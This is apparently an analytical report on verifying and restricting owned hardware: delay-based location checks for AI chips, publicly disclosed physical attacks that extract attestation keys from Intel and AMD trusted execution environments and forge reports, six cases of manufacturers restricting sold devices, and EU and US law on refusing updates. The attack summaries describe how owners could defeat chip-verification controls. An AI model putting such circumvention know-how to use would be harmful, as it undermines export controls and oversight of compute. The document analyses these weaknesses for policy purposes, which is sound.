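The owner can slow down a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Delay can therefore show that a chip is close to a server, but not that it is far away. Under a rule based on this method, owners would have to prove that their chips are near an approved place, and a slow reply would be a reason to investigate. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links and hollow fibre, which carry signals at almost 300 km per millisecond. This raises the limit for a 10 ms round trip to about 1,500 km.

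Whether a reply time locates a chip precisely enough depends on how far the server is from the restricted area. If a rule barred a chip from mainland China, a 10 ms reply to a server in Singapore would be good evidence of compliance, since the mainland is more than 1,500 km away. The same reply to a server in Taipei would not show compliance, because the mainland coast is less than 200 km from the city. The round trip to Taipei would have to take less than 2 ms, and less still if the verifier allowed for faster links.

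The chip must also sign the reply. Otherwise the owner could use an ordinary computer near the server to answer the questions while the chip worked on another continent. This computer cannot prepare answers in advance because of the nonce, and it cannot sign them without the chip's key. It could forward each question to the chip, but the extra distance would measurably delay the reply.

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, judges delay-based methods the most promising and considers a software-only version feasible in the near future. Setting it up and running it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. IAPS suggests combining it with a central registry of chips. The scheme is cheap partly because it uses existing chips, so it depends on how well those chips protect their keys.

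### Extracted keys and forged reports

Anyone who copies an attestation key out of a chip can sign false reports with it. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams showed that people with physical access to a server could obtain such keys from Intel and AMD processors, or forge reports in other ways. The equipment was cheap:

| Attack | Disclosed | Cost of hardware | Protections affected |
|---|---|---|---|
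| Battering RAM | 2025 | under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent |

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV are trusted execution environments. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed an attack called Battering RAM. Intel acknowledges that this attack and another called WireTap can expose SGX attestation keys. Both attacks were specific to servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

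*TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, extended the problem to current servers with DDR5 memory. In some cases, the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers also forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and that it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

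Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google developed the DDRop attack. On Intel TDX, it gave them full control of protected virtual machines and let them forge attestation, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Its effect on AMD's system was more limited. The weakness is in the hardware, so a simple software patch is not feasible.

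Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings. They replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only after it learns of the theft.

The companies' position is reasonable for a cloud customer whose provider guards its buildings and does not want to attack its own servers. TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system and a few minutes with the hardware, according to a news report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). A burglar would struggle to get both. But an owner who wants to escape a restriction already has both, so the attacks that manufacturers exclude are the main threat when the aim is to control the owner.

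The attacks also weaken Nvidia's system, although the extracted keys belong to Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia's confidential computing requires a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, and Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises this machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. The TEE.fail researchers said that stolen keys let attackers run AI workloads without any of the protections that the reports are meant to guarantee.

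None of these attacks read the identity key in the GPU's fuses. Gu and colleagues say that opening the chip to probe its internal connections would be difficult and would probably destroy it. A GPU's signed report on its own firmware is therefore still fairly good evidence, but the main processor's report on the surrounding server is much weaker if the owner has a motive to forge it. The verifier may know that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware without knowing which software is using the GPU. A location check would need a reply signed by the GPU itself, because an owner could extract the main processor's key and copy it to a computer next to the verifier's server.

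## What happened when manufacturers restricted devices people already owned?

Between 2010 and 2025, companies restricted game consoles, printers, drones, televisions, solar inverters and phones that they had already sold or shipped. Some owners could refuse the restriction if they gave up something else, some avoided it because their device was offline, and others could not avoid it. The six cases here all drew press coverage or lawsuits, and restrictions that nobody noticed are left out, so the cases are a poor guide to how often manufacturers do this.

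### Sony removes Linux from the PlayStation 3

Early models of the PlayStation 3 had a feature called Other OS, which let owners install a second operating system, such as Linux, and use the console as a computer. On 28 March 2010, Sony announced in PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) that firmware version 3.21, due on 1 April, would disable the feature. Sony cited "security concerns" without describing them, and added that the change would help owners keep their access to content from Sony and its partners. Sony may therefore have been as concerned with protecting games and films as with protecting owners.

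Owners could decline the update, but Sony said that those who did would be unable to sign in to the PlayStation Network, play online, or play any game or Blu-ray film that required version 3.21 or later. The number of games and films they could not play would grow as new ones were released. Owners who accepted the update lost Other OS, along with any data they had stored in its part of the hard drive and not backed up.

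Seven groups of owners sued Sony, the first on 27 April 2010. In *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*, their lawyers, Rivas, Fisher and Pizzirusso (2016), said that about 10 million consoles were sold in the US for roughly $400 to $600 each. Sony argued that its terms of service allowed the removal and that most buyers had not cared about the feature.

In 2014, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a computer-intrusion claim in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* because the owners had "voluntarily installed" the update. But it revived a claim of unfair business practice, in which the owners argued that they could not reasonably have avoided the loss, since refusing the update would have cut them off from the network. It also revived claims about misleading advertising. The court decided only which claims could go ahead, not whether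 Sony had broken the law.

Under the first proposed settlement, Sony would have paid $55 to each owner who could prove they had used Other OS and $9 to others who claimed a loss. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to approve it in January 2017. She objected to the claims process and to the lawyers' request for $2.25 million, which she found disproportionate to what owners would recover, according to Courthouse News.

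The judge approved a second version of the settlement on 8 June 2018, more than eight years after the update. The order, *In re Sony PS3 “Other OS” Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2018), set up a $3.75 million fund to pay each claimant up to $65. The lawyers received $1.25 million and five named owners received $3,500 each, which left about $2.48 million before administrative costs. That was enough to pay $65 to about 38,000 people, fewer than four for every thousand consoles sold. Sony denied wrongdoing, and the settlement did not restore the feature.

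### HP blocks other makers' cartridges

Unlike PlayStation owners, many HP customers had no new update to refuse, because the restriction was already in their printers. On 13 September 2016, thousands of HP printers with other makers' cartridges began to show an error message, according to Gibbs Law Group's *HP Ink Cartridge Class Action Lawsuit*. Two weeks later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote to HP's chief executive. In *Say No to DRM* (2016), EFF accused the company of activating a dormant feature and disguising this as a security update.

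According to Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, HP had sold about 220,000 of these printers in Australia, and a large number contained the blocking technology. Some had it when they were sold, and others got it from firmware that customers downloaded later. HP had not disclosed it. In many cases the error message indicated that the cartridge was damaged, so owners had no reason to suspect the printer.

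A start date in code that was already installed could explain why so many failures happened on one day. If that is what happened, an owner who refused every update in September 2016 would still have been unable to use the cartridge.

Within weeks, HP's chief operating officer, Jon Flaxman, admitted that the company had not been open enough about the feature and promised an optional update to remove the block, Fortune (2016) reported. HP later gave the ACCC a court-enforceable undertaking to compensate affected customers. In the United States, it denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $1.5 million and not to reactivate the block on certain OfficeJet models, according to a court notice published by PR Newswire (2019).

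The American promise covered only the listed models, and HP kept using the method on others. *Cartridges en printers onbruikbaar door HP update*, which Reijneveld (2023) wrote for the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond, describes another update that blocked cartridges in the Netherlands in May 2023. That month, HP's support forum also received more than 70 reports of OfficeJet printers that showed only an error code and no longer responded. HP staff said the fault affected a limited number of machines. By then HP was printing a warning on the box that cartridges without an HP chip might not work or might stop working. Buyers who read it knew a restriction could come, but not when or which cartridges it would affect.

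Dutch owners had little recourse, because a court had held that printer makers need not let customers reverse an update. Some American owners did better. PC Gamer reported that a 2025 settlement lets owners of certain HP models decline the cartridge-blocking update and keep using other brands, although HP again avoided a large payout and admitted no fault. In a separate case, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed antitrust claims over an HP update but allowed the customers to try again (Wood, 2025, *HP Ditches Antitrust Suit Over Third-Party Ink, For Now*).

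None of this stopped the January 2026 firmware that blocked more cartridges. Manufacturers now also face pressure from EPEAT 2.0, an environmental standard for electronics launched in December 2025, which prohibits certified printers from blocking remanufactured cartridges. When Jacobs reported on the standard, its new register listed 163 products and no printers. A manufacturer can also comply by selling remanufactured cartridges itself, so the standard may not end blocking by firmware.

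### DJI and Google act on dangerous batteries

In the summer of 2017, some owners of the Spark, a small drone made by the Chinese company DJI, reported that their drones had fallen out of the sky. DJI said the fault affected only a small number of drones, according to Fortune (2017). It released firmware that changed how the Spark manages power and set a deadline of 1 September, after which a Spark would not take off unless its owner had updated both the aircraft and the battery. In a statement quoted in sUAS News' *DJI Spark owners must update firmware by 1st September 2017* (2017), DJI said it had made the update mandatory to maximise flight safety and reliability.

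The flight app prompted owners to download the update, which they could also install from a desktop computer. The update also included improvements unrelated to the fault, such as support for DJI's video goggles. IBTimes UK noted that DJI did not explain how it would ground drones that had not been updated. DJI could have done it without connecting to the drones, by having the app refuse to start any drone with old firmware. The BBC's *DJI drone owners told to update or be grounded* reported that the order led some owners to question how much control DJI kept over their drones. The coverage dates from before the deadline, so it is not clear how many Sparks DJI grounded.

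On 8 January 2025, Google began sending an automatic update to all Pixel 4a phones, a model it had launched in 2020. The update reduced battery capacity and charging performance on some of them. Google's *Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program* (2025) described the update's purpose as improving the "stability" of the battery's performance.

Android Authority's *There is even more to the Google Pixel 4a's horrific battery update* (2025) examined the update's code and found that it limited only phones with battery cells made by Lishen, one of two suppliers. The update lowered these cells' maximum voltage from 4.45 to 3.95 volts. On the phone's original charge curve, 3.95 volts corresponds to 56% of a full battery, so owners of these phones lost about 44% of their usable charge. The update also halved the maximum charging speed.

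Google told affected owners by email and on the phone itself that an update was coming, but its programme page did not mention overheating, the main reason for the update. The *Product Safety Report* published by Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards on 14 November 2025 stated that the batteries could overheat in normal use and posed a risk of fire. The phone did not meet UK safety rules. The ACCC also published a recall notice, in which it told Australians to check that they had the update and said they did not need to return the phone.

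Owners of affected phones could choose a free battery, $50, or a $100 discount on a new Pixel, according to Android Authority (2025). Google stopped offering these on 8 January 2026.

Some owners wanted to keep the old software, and Google made that steadily harder. Around 22 January 2025, it removed every earlier version of the Pixel 4a's firmware from its download site, according to 9to5Google's *Google removes old Pixel 4a updates after battery patch* (2025). Some owners had turned off automatic installation in a hidden settings menu, which worked for months. In July, several of them wrote on Reddit that their phones had updated anyway, according to Android Authority's *Google just forced some Pixel 4a holdouts to finally install their battery-nerfing* (2025). The evidence is a handful of posts, and nobody outside Google knows how the update got through. The setting was part of Google's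 software, so owners could rely on it only as long as Google let it work.

### Samsung blocks looted televisions

During unrest in South Africa in July 2021, looters took televisions from a Samsung warehouse at Cato Ridge, in KwaZulu-Natal. Samsung responded with a function called TV Block. When a set connects to the internet, Samsung's servers check its serial number against a list of stolen sets and disable it if the number is listed, according to NewsDay.

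The Next Web's *Samsung says it can remotely brick any of its TVs* (2021) reported that all Samsung televisions already had a function that let the company disable them remotely, so Samsung did not need to send out new firmware. Samsung revealed the function in a press release on 3 August, according to gHacks' *Samsung can disable its TVs using Kill Switch functionality*. The release, reproduced in Digital TV News' *TV Block Function implemented on Samsung TVs in South Africa* (2021), said the aim was to prevent a second-hand market in stolen sets. Samsung gave no figure for how many sets it blocked.

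Samsung's block on the looted televisions overrode no owner's consent, because the looters did not own them. Customers whose sets Samsung blocked by mistake had more reason to worry, although they could send proof of purchase to a company email address, according to SpeedGuide's *Samsung can remotely disable stolen TVs* (2021). So did everyone else with a Samsung television, since their sets contained the same kill switch and kept working only because their serial numbers were not on the block list.

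### Deye inverters stop working in the United States

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that household appliances use. In November 2024, some American homeowners found that their inverters had stopped working. Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, made the hardware and software. The American company Sol-Ark sells Deye's inverters under its own name.

The shutdowns appear to have been meant to enforce exclusive sales territories. EG4 Electronics (2024), which sells competing inverters and had an interest in its rival's trouble, said in a statement of 19 November that the shutdown messages referred to exclusivity agreements. In *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, a discussion on an electricians' forum, contributors said that Sol-Ark had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States and that Deye had shut down units imported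 outside that arrangement. A forum thread is weak evidence, and one contributor mentioned owners who said they had bought genuine Sol-Ark units.

Deye disputed this account. It told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters" had shown a message, all in the United States, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected them. Sol-Ark denied any control over Deye's actions. But BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reported shutdowns in two other countries, and found that only inverters without an internet connection would keep working. If so, the restriction depended in some way on an internet connection. Deye's denial could still be literally true if a check in the inverters' firmware shut them down after they went online, without a command from Deye at the time.

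Sol-Ark offered affected owners equivalent inverters at a reduced price until 31 December 2024. Owners would have had to pay again for equipment that had worked until then. A disabled inverter could also leave an off-grid home without mains-voltage electricity.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Restriction and reason | How it reached the device | Notice to owners | Cost of refusing | Number of devices | Outcome |
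|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3, 2010 | No more Linux; Sony cited security | Firmware update, which owners could decline | Four days | Online play, newer games and films | About 10 million sold in the US | $3.75 million settlement in 2018; feature not restored |
| HP printers, from 2016 | No cartridges with non-HP chips; HP cites security | Code present at sale or added by an update | None in 2016; later a general warning on the box | Missed security fixes, no ink subscription | About 220,000 sold in Australia; total unknown | Removal update, compensation, US settlements; blocks continue on other models |
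| DJI Spark, 2017 | No take-off without the update; flight safety | Deadline; DJI did not explain the method | At least ten days | The use of the drone | Unknown | Number grounded unknown |
| Samsung televisions, 2021 | Looted sets disabled; theft | Built-in function and a list of serial numbers | Press release after the looting | Keeping the set offline | Unknown | Proof of purchase reverses mistakes |
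| Deye inverters, 2024 | Inverters disabled; apparently sales territory | Disputed, but offline units kept working | Message on the screen | Keeping the inverter offline | "A few", according to Deye | Discounted replacements until the end of 2024 |
| Pixel 4a, 2025 | About 44% less usable charge; fire risk | Automatic update | Email and phone notice, without the fire risk | Fire risk; refusal later failed for some | Unknown; only phones with one supplier's cells | Free battery, $50 or $100 discount until January 2026 |

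### When owners could refuse

Owners could avoid a restriction by refusing an update only when the restriction required one. Sony and Google had to install new firmware, so owners who prevented the installation kept the old function. Samsung's televisions already contained the block, as did many of HP's printers in 2016. Their owners could not have avoided it by declining updates, and most had no way of knowing it was there.

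Staying offline protected the televisions and apparently the inverters, because the restriction took effect only after the device connected. An owner who uses a television with an aerial or a games console loses little by keeping it offline. An inverter owner may lose remote monitoring but still gets electricity. For a PlayStation owner who mainly played online, going offline meant losing the same online access that Sony withdrew from owners who refused the update.

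The manufacturer largely decides how much an owner loses by refusing an update, because it chooses what to make conditional on installing it. Owners who refused HP's update lost little unless they wanted its ink subscription. Those who refused Sony's lost more, and their losses grew over time. A DJI Spark owner could technically refuse the update but would have gained nothing by keeping the old firmware, because the drone would not have been able to fly.

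The Pixel 4a update came closest to being impossible for owners to refuse. Google sent it automatically, removed the older versions and, by July, had apparently bypassed the setting that some owners relied on to block it. Owners could still have kept the phone permanently offline, but few people would want to use a phone that way.

In every case, owners depended on the manufacturer to restore a lost function. HP restored the use of other cartridges on some printers, while Sony paid compensation instead. After eight years of litigation, PlayStation owners received at most $65 each, or 11% to 16% of the console's price. Such a small, late payment is unlikely to deter a large company from removing a feature it considers a threat.

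### Safety, theft, territory and sales

Restrictions aimed at theft are the easiest to justify, because the person affected usually has no right to the device. They can also be precise. Samsung targeted individual serial numbers and offered a way to correct mistakes, although customers had to prove their purchase after their television had already stopped working. Innocent buyers are a harder case, because someone who bought a looted set from a market trader may not have known it was stolen and would have no valid receipt.

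Territorial restrictions affect people who paid for a genuine product. If the forum's account of the Deye shutdown is right, the manufacturer and its distributor had agreed who could sell inverters in the United States, and the homeowners had no part in that agreement. Deye could have acted against the importers rather than disabling the inverters. Disabling them would have been quicker, but it made households bear the losses from a commercial dispute.

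HP's block also helps it sell ink, whatever the block's security value, so it matters whether buyers know about it before they choose a printer. A buyer who has read the warning on the box can compare the price of HP's ink with the price of ink for a rival's printer. HP's customers in 2016 had no such chance, and the company later compensated some of them. Sony's case is harder to classify because Sony gave a security reason but also removed a feature it had used to sell the console.

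Safety is the best reason for a manufacturer to override an owner's refusal, because other people may get hurt. A falling drone can hit a passer-by, and a phone that catches fire at night endangers everyone in the building. The owner can't accept those risks on other people's behalf. An automatic update also reaches people who would never read a recall notice or send a phone back.

The Pixel 4a may not have needed such a severe cut. The Office for Product Safety and Standards rated the risk as low in its full report. Google could have offered the free battery first and limited only the phones whose owners did not respond, though that would have left faulty batteries at full voltage for longer. Google also made its decision harder to defend by not mentioning overheating, because owners saw a large loss and no danger that would explain it. Some owners who blocked the update may have thought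 they were only protecting their battery life.

In July 2025 Google announced a similar limit for the Pixel 6a, but its *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2025) gave the risk of overheating as the reason from the start. The ACCC recorded incidents in which the phone had caused serious burns. The update was again mandatory, but the limit begins only after 400 charge cycles, with a reminder at 375, so owners have time to replace the battery first. Replacing the battery removes the limit.

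## Does an owner have a right to decline an update?

Neither the European Union nor the United States gives owners a general right to decline an update. European law comes closer. It already gives some protection to consumers and to buyers of televisions, and from December 2027 it will require many products to include a way to turn off automatic security updates. American owners have to rely on their contract, consumer-protection law or an anti-hacking statute. Most of these rules protect a company that buys servers less than someone who buys a home printer.

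### The off switch in the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", broadly any hardware or software that can connect to another device or a network. Printers, phones and routers qualify. Some products, such as medical devices, are exempt, according to Mondaq's *CRA Countdown* (2026).

Where automatic security updates suit a product, the Act requires its manufacturer to turn them on by default, with "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism". Users must also be able to postpone an update, and the instructions must explain how to turn automatic updates off. A setting in a hidden menu, which some Pixel 4a owners relied on, would probably not meet the opt-out requirement. The requirement might not have covered the Pixel update anyway, because the Act is about cybersecurity and Google limited the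 phone's battery because of a fire risk.

Manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from functionality updates "where technically feasible", so that users do not have to install new functions just to get the latest security fixes, according to the Act's preamble. HP's customers have this problem with cartridge blocks. HP could argue that the block is a security measure, or that it cannot feasibly separate the block from security fixes, though its 2016 update without the block would make the second argument hard to sustain. Breaking the Act's rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

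Another requirement is that products protect their programs and settings against "any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". Read literally, this could cover a manufacturer that removes a function without asking. However, it appears in a list of defences against attackers, and a court might well apply it only to attackers. No court has had reason to decide, because the requirement does not apply yet.

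The Act's security requirements also do not stop a manufacturer from withholding a service from owners who opt out of updates, as Sony did when it blocked PlayStation owners who declined an update from its online network.

The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report serious security problems since 11 September 2026, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirmed both dates in July 2026. Apart from the reporting duty, the Act covers products already on the market before December 2027 only if they later undergo a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects their compliance with the security requirements or alters their intended purpose. A printer sold in 2026 will therefore probably never come under the opt-out rule. In theory,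 a manufacturer could bring an old device under the Act by restricting it so severely that its purpose changed, but blocking some cartridges does not change a printer's purpose.

### What consumers give up by refusing

Two European directives from 2019 deal with updates as a matter of contract. Member states had to turn them into national law, which has applied since January 2022.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019) covers goods that businesses sell to consumers (people acting outside their trade or profession), including devices that cannot work without their software. The seller must tell the buyer about updates "necessary to keep those goods in conformity" and supply them for as long as the buyer can reasonably expect. Goods are in conformity if they match the contract and have the qualities normal for their type.

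According to the directive's preamble, consumers should remain free to choose whether to install these updates. But if a consumer refuses one, the seller is no longer liable for a fault "resulting solely from the lack of the relevant update", provided the seller explained the consequences and the installation instructions were sound. Suppose someone buys a smart lock and declines an update that keeps it working with new phones. They cannot demand a refund when the lock fails to recognise their new phone, but they can still claim if the motor breaks.

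The directive may also help a consumer who accepts an update and loses a function. The preamble makes the seller responsible for correcting the problem if an update takes the goods out of conformity. Compatibility is one of the qualities buyers can expect, so the owner of a printer that begins to reject other makers' cartridges has an arguable claim. The seller has a defence if the buyer was specifically told of the limitation before the sale and "expressly and separately accepted" it. HP discloses the limitation on the box, but buying the printer is hardly separate acceptance. A court could still decide that printer buyers no longer expect other makers' cartridges to work.

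Even a consumer who wins may not get the function back. The claim is against the seller, often a shop that cannot sign firmware, so the likely result is a partial or full refund. The seller's basic liability lasts two years from delivery and covers faults that existed at delivery, so it is hard to apply to a function that the manufacturer removed later. Many owners of the ageing OfficeJet Pro 7720 would have been too late to claim over HP's January 2026 firmware.

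The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers digital content and services, such as apps and cloud storage, and is stricter about unwanted changes. A company that supplies a service over a period of time can change it beyond what conformity requires only if "the contract allows, and provides a valid reason for, such a modification". The company must also explain the change and cannot charge extra for it. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the consumer has 30 days to cancel, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

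The directive's rule on modifications would be useful for firmware, but the directive excludes software sold with a device. The directive on goods covers that software and has no matching rule. A consumer therefore has clearer rights when a film-streaming service loses a feature than when the television does.

### Televisions that must work as before

European ecodesign rules, which set energy and environmental standards for products, most clearly protect people who refuse an update. In the rules for electronic displays, such as televisions and monitors, the article *Circumvention and software updates* states: "No performance change shall occur as result of rejecting the update."

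The same article bars an update from worsening a display's energy consumption or other declared figures without the "explicit consent of the end-user prior to the update". If new firmware would make a television brighter but raise its power use by 10%, the manufacturer would have to ask the owner first. If the owner said no, the set would have to perform as it did before. The rule covers the product regardless of who buys it, so a hotel with 200 televisions has the same protection as a household.

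It is less clear what else counts as performance. The declared figures are measurements such as power consumption, and the article's other provisions concern cheating in energy tests. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a device's performance, in this sense, has not changed when its owner refuses an update and loses a streaming app.

### Contracts and hacking law in the United States

American buyers own their devices but often have only a licence to use the firmware. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a federal appeals court held that software customers are licensees if the copyright holder calls the deal a licence, significantly restricts transfers and places notable limits on use. Licences often allow the manufacturer to send updates, and American courts generally enforce such terms if the customer had fair notice and agreed to them. These terms do not block every claim, however. PlayStation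 owners were able to pursue some of their claims against Sony despite its terms of service.

Owners have challenged restrictive updates mainly under state consumer-protection laws, which prohibit unfair and deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar federal law, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Being able to refuse an update can therefore hurt an owner's claim, because the manufacturer can argue that the owner could have avoided the loss by declining. The owner's best answer is that declining would have meant losing something else they had paid for. A deception claim is simpler if the manufacturer advertised a function and then removed it, or described a restriction as a security fix.

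Some owners have also sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act prohibits knowingly sending code to a computer and intentionally causing "damage without authorization" as a result. Damage includes making a program or system less available, so firmware that disables a function could qualify. A private claimant usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which one printer owner could not do alone.

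Proving that the update was unauthorised is harder. PlayStation owners lost this claim because they had installed Sony's firmware voluntarily. An owner whose phone updated after they had switched off automatic updates would have a better case, unless they had agreed to such updates in the licence. An owner could also argue that they agreed only to the update the manufacturer described, and not to a concealed restriction.

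Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, and firmware is usually copyrighted. Declining an update doesn't break a lock, so the ban doesn't affect refusal. It matters to owners who want to remove a restriction that came with an update they accepted or was already on the device when they bought it.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks. The October 2024 exemptions let owners break locks to repair consumer devices, vehicles and medical equipment, and to run other software on phones, smart televisions and routers. They do not permit anyone to sell tools for breaking the locks. They also do not require manufacturers to help, so an owner may have the legal right to replace the firmware on a device that still rejects any firmware the manufacturer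 has not signed.

### The case against Deere

Farmers had a similar problem with John Deere tractors. Deere makes the only software tools that can perform every electronic repair on its equipment, and it had supplied them only to authorised dealers, according to Power Progress' *Deere, FTC settle farmer’s right to repair dispute* (2026). The FTC sued on 15 January 2025, and five states were also plaintiffs. They accused Deere of illegally monopolising repairs, causing delays and raising prices.

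The parties agreed to settle on 8 July 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *Deere settles lawsuit by FTC, states over equipment repair restrictions*). For ten years, Deere would have to give farmers and independent repairers the same resources as its dealers. It would have to share new tools once more than half of its dealers had them. Deere admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay $1 million towards the states' legal costs. The settlement still needed approval from a federal judge, Iain Johnston. In April Deere had agreed to pay $99 million in a separate class action.

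The settlement would require Deere to provide tools for reprogramming and restarting machines, according to Mondaq's *Right To Repair Alert* (2026), and to file regular compliance reports with the FTC. With these tools, a farmer could reload a tractor's software without waiting for a dealer, which matters a great deal at harvest time. But the published terms cover access to dealers' resources, and dealers do not need Deere's signing key to do repairs. The settlement would therefore not let farmers write their own firmware, and it does not address a farmer's right to refuse Deere's updates.

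The case is still useful to business owners because farmers buy tractors for work, and antitrust law protected them whether or not they were consumers. But it did so only because the FTC and the states could argue that Deere had a monopoly, and they spent 18 months on the case before it settled.

### A company that buys AI servers

| Rule | Who benefits | A company buying AI servers |
|---|---|---|
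| EU: opt-out from automatic security updates | Users of most connected products, from December 2027 | Probably not |
| EU: security fixes separate from new functions | The same users | Yes, where feasible |
| EU: remedies for faulty goods with software | Consumers | No, unless national law extends them |
| EU: no performance change after refusal | Buyers of televisions and monitors | No |
| US: hacking law | Anyone with enough loss from unauthorised damage | Yes, if it did not authorise the update |
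| US: exemptions for repair | Owners of listed types of device | No exemption for servers in general |

The Cyber Resilience Act protects businesses as well as consumers, but its preamble exempts two groups of products from the rules on automatic updates. The first is components for other products, which would include most AI accelerators, since manufacturers sell them to go into servers. The second is equipment for professional networks, where an automatic update could interfere with operations. This exemption suits most data centres, whose staff prefer to test updates and install them on their own schedule, but it does not legally protect them if a manufacturer makes an update a condition of something else they need, such as technical support. The main rules will not cover accelerators already in use before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them.

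*Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/424* (2019) sets separate ecodesign rules for servers. It mentions computers for "deep learning artificial intelligence applications" and defines accelerators to include graphics processors, so the drafters knew about this kind of hardware. Like the television rules, it bans products that detect a test and change their behaviour, but it leaves out the rule that protects owners who refuse updates. According to the European Commission's guidance, manufacturers must make the latest server firmware available and provide security updates free of charge. Server owners therefore have a right to receive updates but no stated right to refuse them without penalty. The Commission is reviewing the regulation and could add the missing rule.

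The directive on consumer goods excludes companies, although member states may extend its protection to small businesses. In the last round of exemptions in the United States, campaigners asked for permission to break digital locks on commercial and industrial equipment in general. The Librarian of Congress allowed it only for food-preparation equipment such as ice-cream machines.

Companies therefore depend mainly on their contracts. A buyer could insist that the manufacturer install nothing without written consent, keep older firmware available and describe every change. A company that orders 100,000 accelerators might get such terms, but a small neocloud (a company that rents out AI accelerators) may have to accept the manufacturer's standard licence if chips are scarce. If the manufacturer breaks even a good contract, the buyer may get only compensation, which is of limited use if its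 customers have already left.

### The argument for compulsory updates

A person who favours compulsory updates could argue as follows:

1. A device with a known security hole can harm people other than its owner.
2. Owners do not bear that harm, so too many of them leave the hole open.
3. Milder measures, such as warnings and automatic updates with an opt-out, leave too many devices unprotected.
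4. The update prevents more harm than it causes.
5. The law should therefore limit an owner's right to refuse it.

Good evidence shows that insecure devices harm people other than their owners. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked cameras, routers and other devices, helped knock major websites offline. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act states that attackers can use an unimportant device to get into a network and then move on to other systems.

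Owners might decline updates that are worth installing because some of the benefit goes to other people. Let b be the benefit of an update to the owner, e its benefit to everyone else, and c the owner's time and risk, all valued in pounds. The owner installs the update if b > c, but it is worth installing whenever b + e > c. Suppose updating a router brings its owner £2 of benefit for £5 of trouble and saves other people £20. The owner refuses, although the total benefit is £22. Compulsion improves matters only when c is greater than b but less than b + e.

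Refusing an update is also becoming more dangerous. Microsoft's security release for November 2026 fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). AI accounts for much of the increase in known flaws. Attackers also use AI to work out which flaw a published fix closes, according to a Google report described in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Each fix can therefore help attackers find the devices whose owners have not installed it.

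The claim that milder measures fail is less certain. Most people leave default settings alone, so an automatic update with an opt-out may reach nearly every device. If 2% of owners opt out, making the update compulsory can affect only that 2%, some of whom will have good reasons for opting out. The European Union has in effect chosen to see whether the default is enough.

### The argument for refusal

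An owner has paid for the device and, within the law, normally decides what happens to it. Few people would accept a carmaker entering their garage at night to remove a seat, even with a refund. This argument from property has limits, since owners must keep their cars roadworthy, but it still requires anyone who wants to override the owner to show that the device endangers someone else.

Owners also plan around what a device can do. A laboratory may have bought PlayStations to run Linux, or a print shop may have priced a year's work assuming it could use cheap ink. An update that removes such a function can cost the owner far more than the device did.

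The case for compulsion is weaker still when a security fix is bundled with a restriction. An owner will install the bundle only if the fix is worth more to them than the trouble of installing it plus the cost of the restriction. Suppose a printer fix is worth £10 to its owner and takes £5 worth of trouble to install, but comes with a cartridge block that will cost the owner £40 in more expensive ink. The owner would install the fix alone but refuses the bundle. The printer stays insecure because the manufacturer combined the two, and the manufacturer could solve the problem by separating them. Compelling owners to install the bundle would instead reward the manufacturer for combining them.

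Updates can also be faulty, and a compulsory update can break many devices at once. In July 2024, 8.5 million Windows devices crashed after the security company CrowdStrike remotely updated software on its clients' machines (McManus 2024, *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI*). Some clients had chosen to delay new versions of the software, but their settings did not apply to this type of update. CrowdStrike later promised them more control. Owners who wait can benefit everyone by keeping working machines running while others discover the faults.

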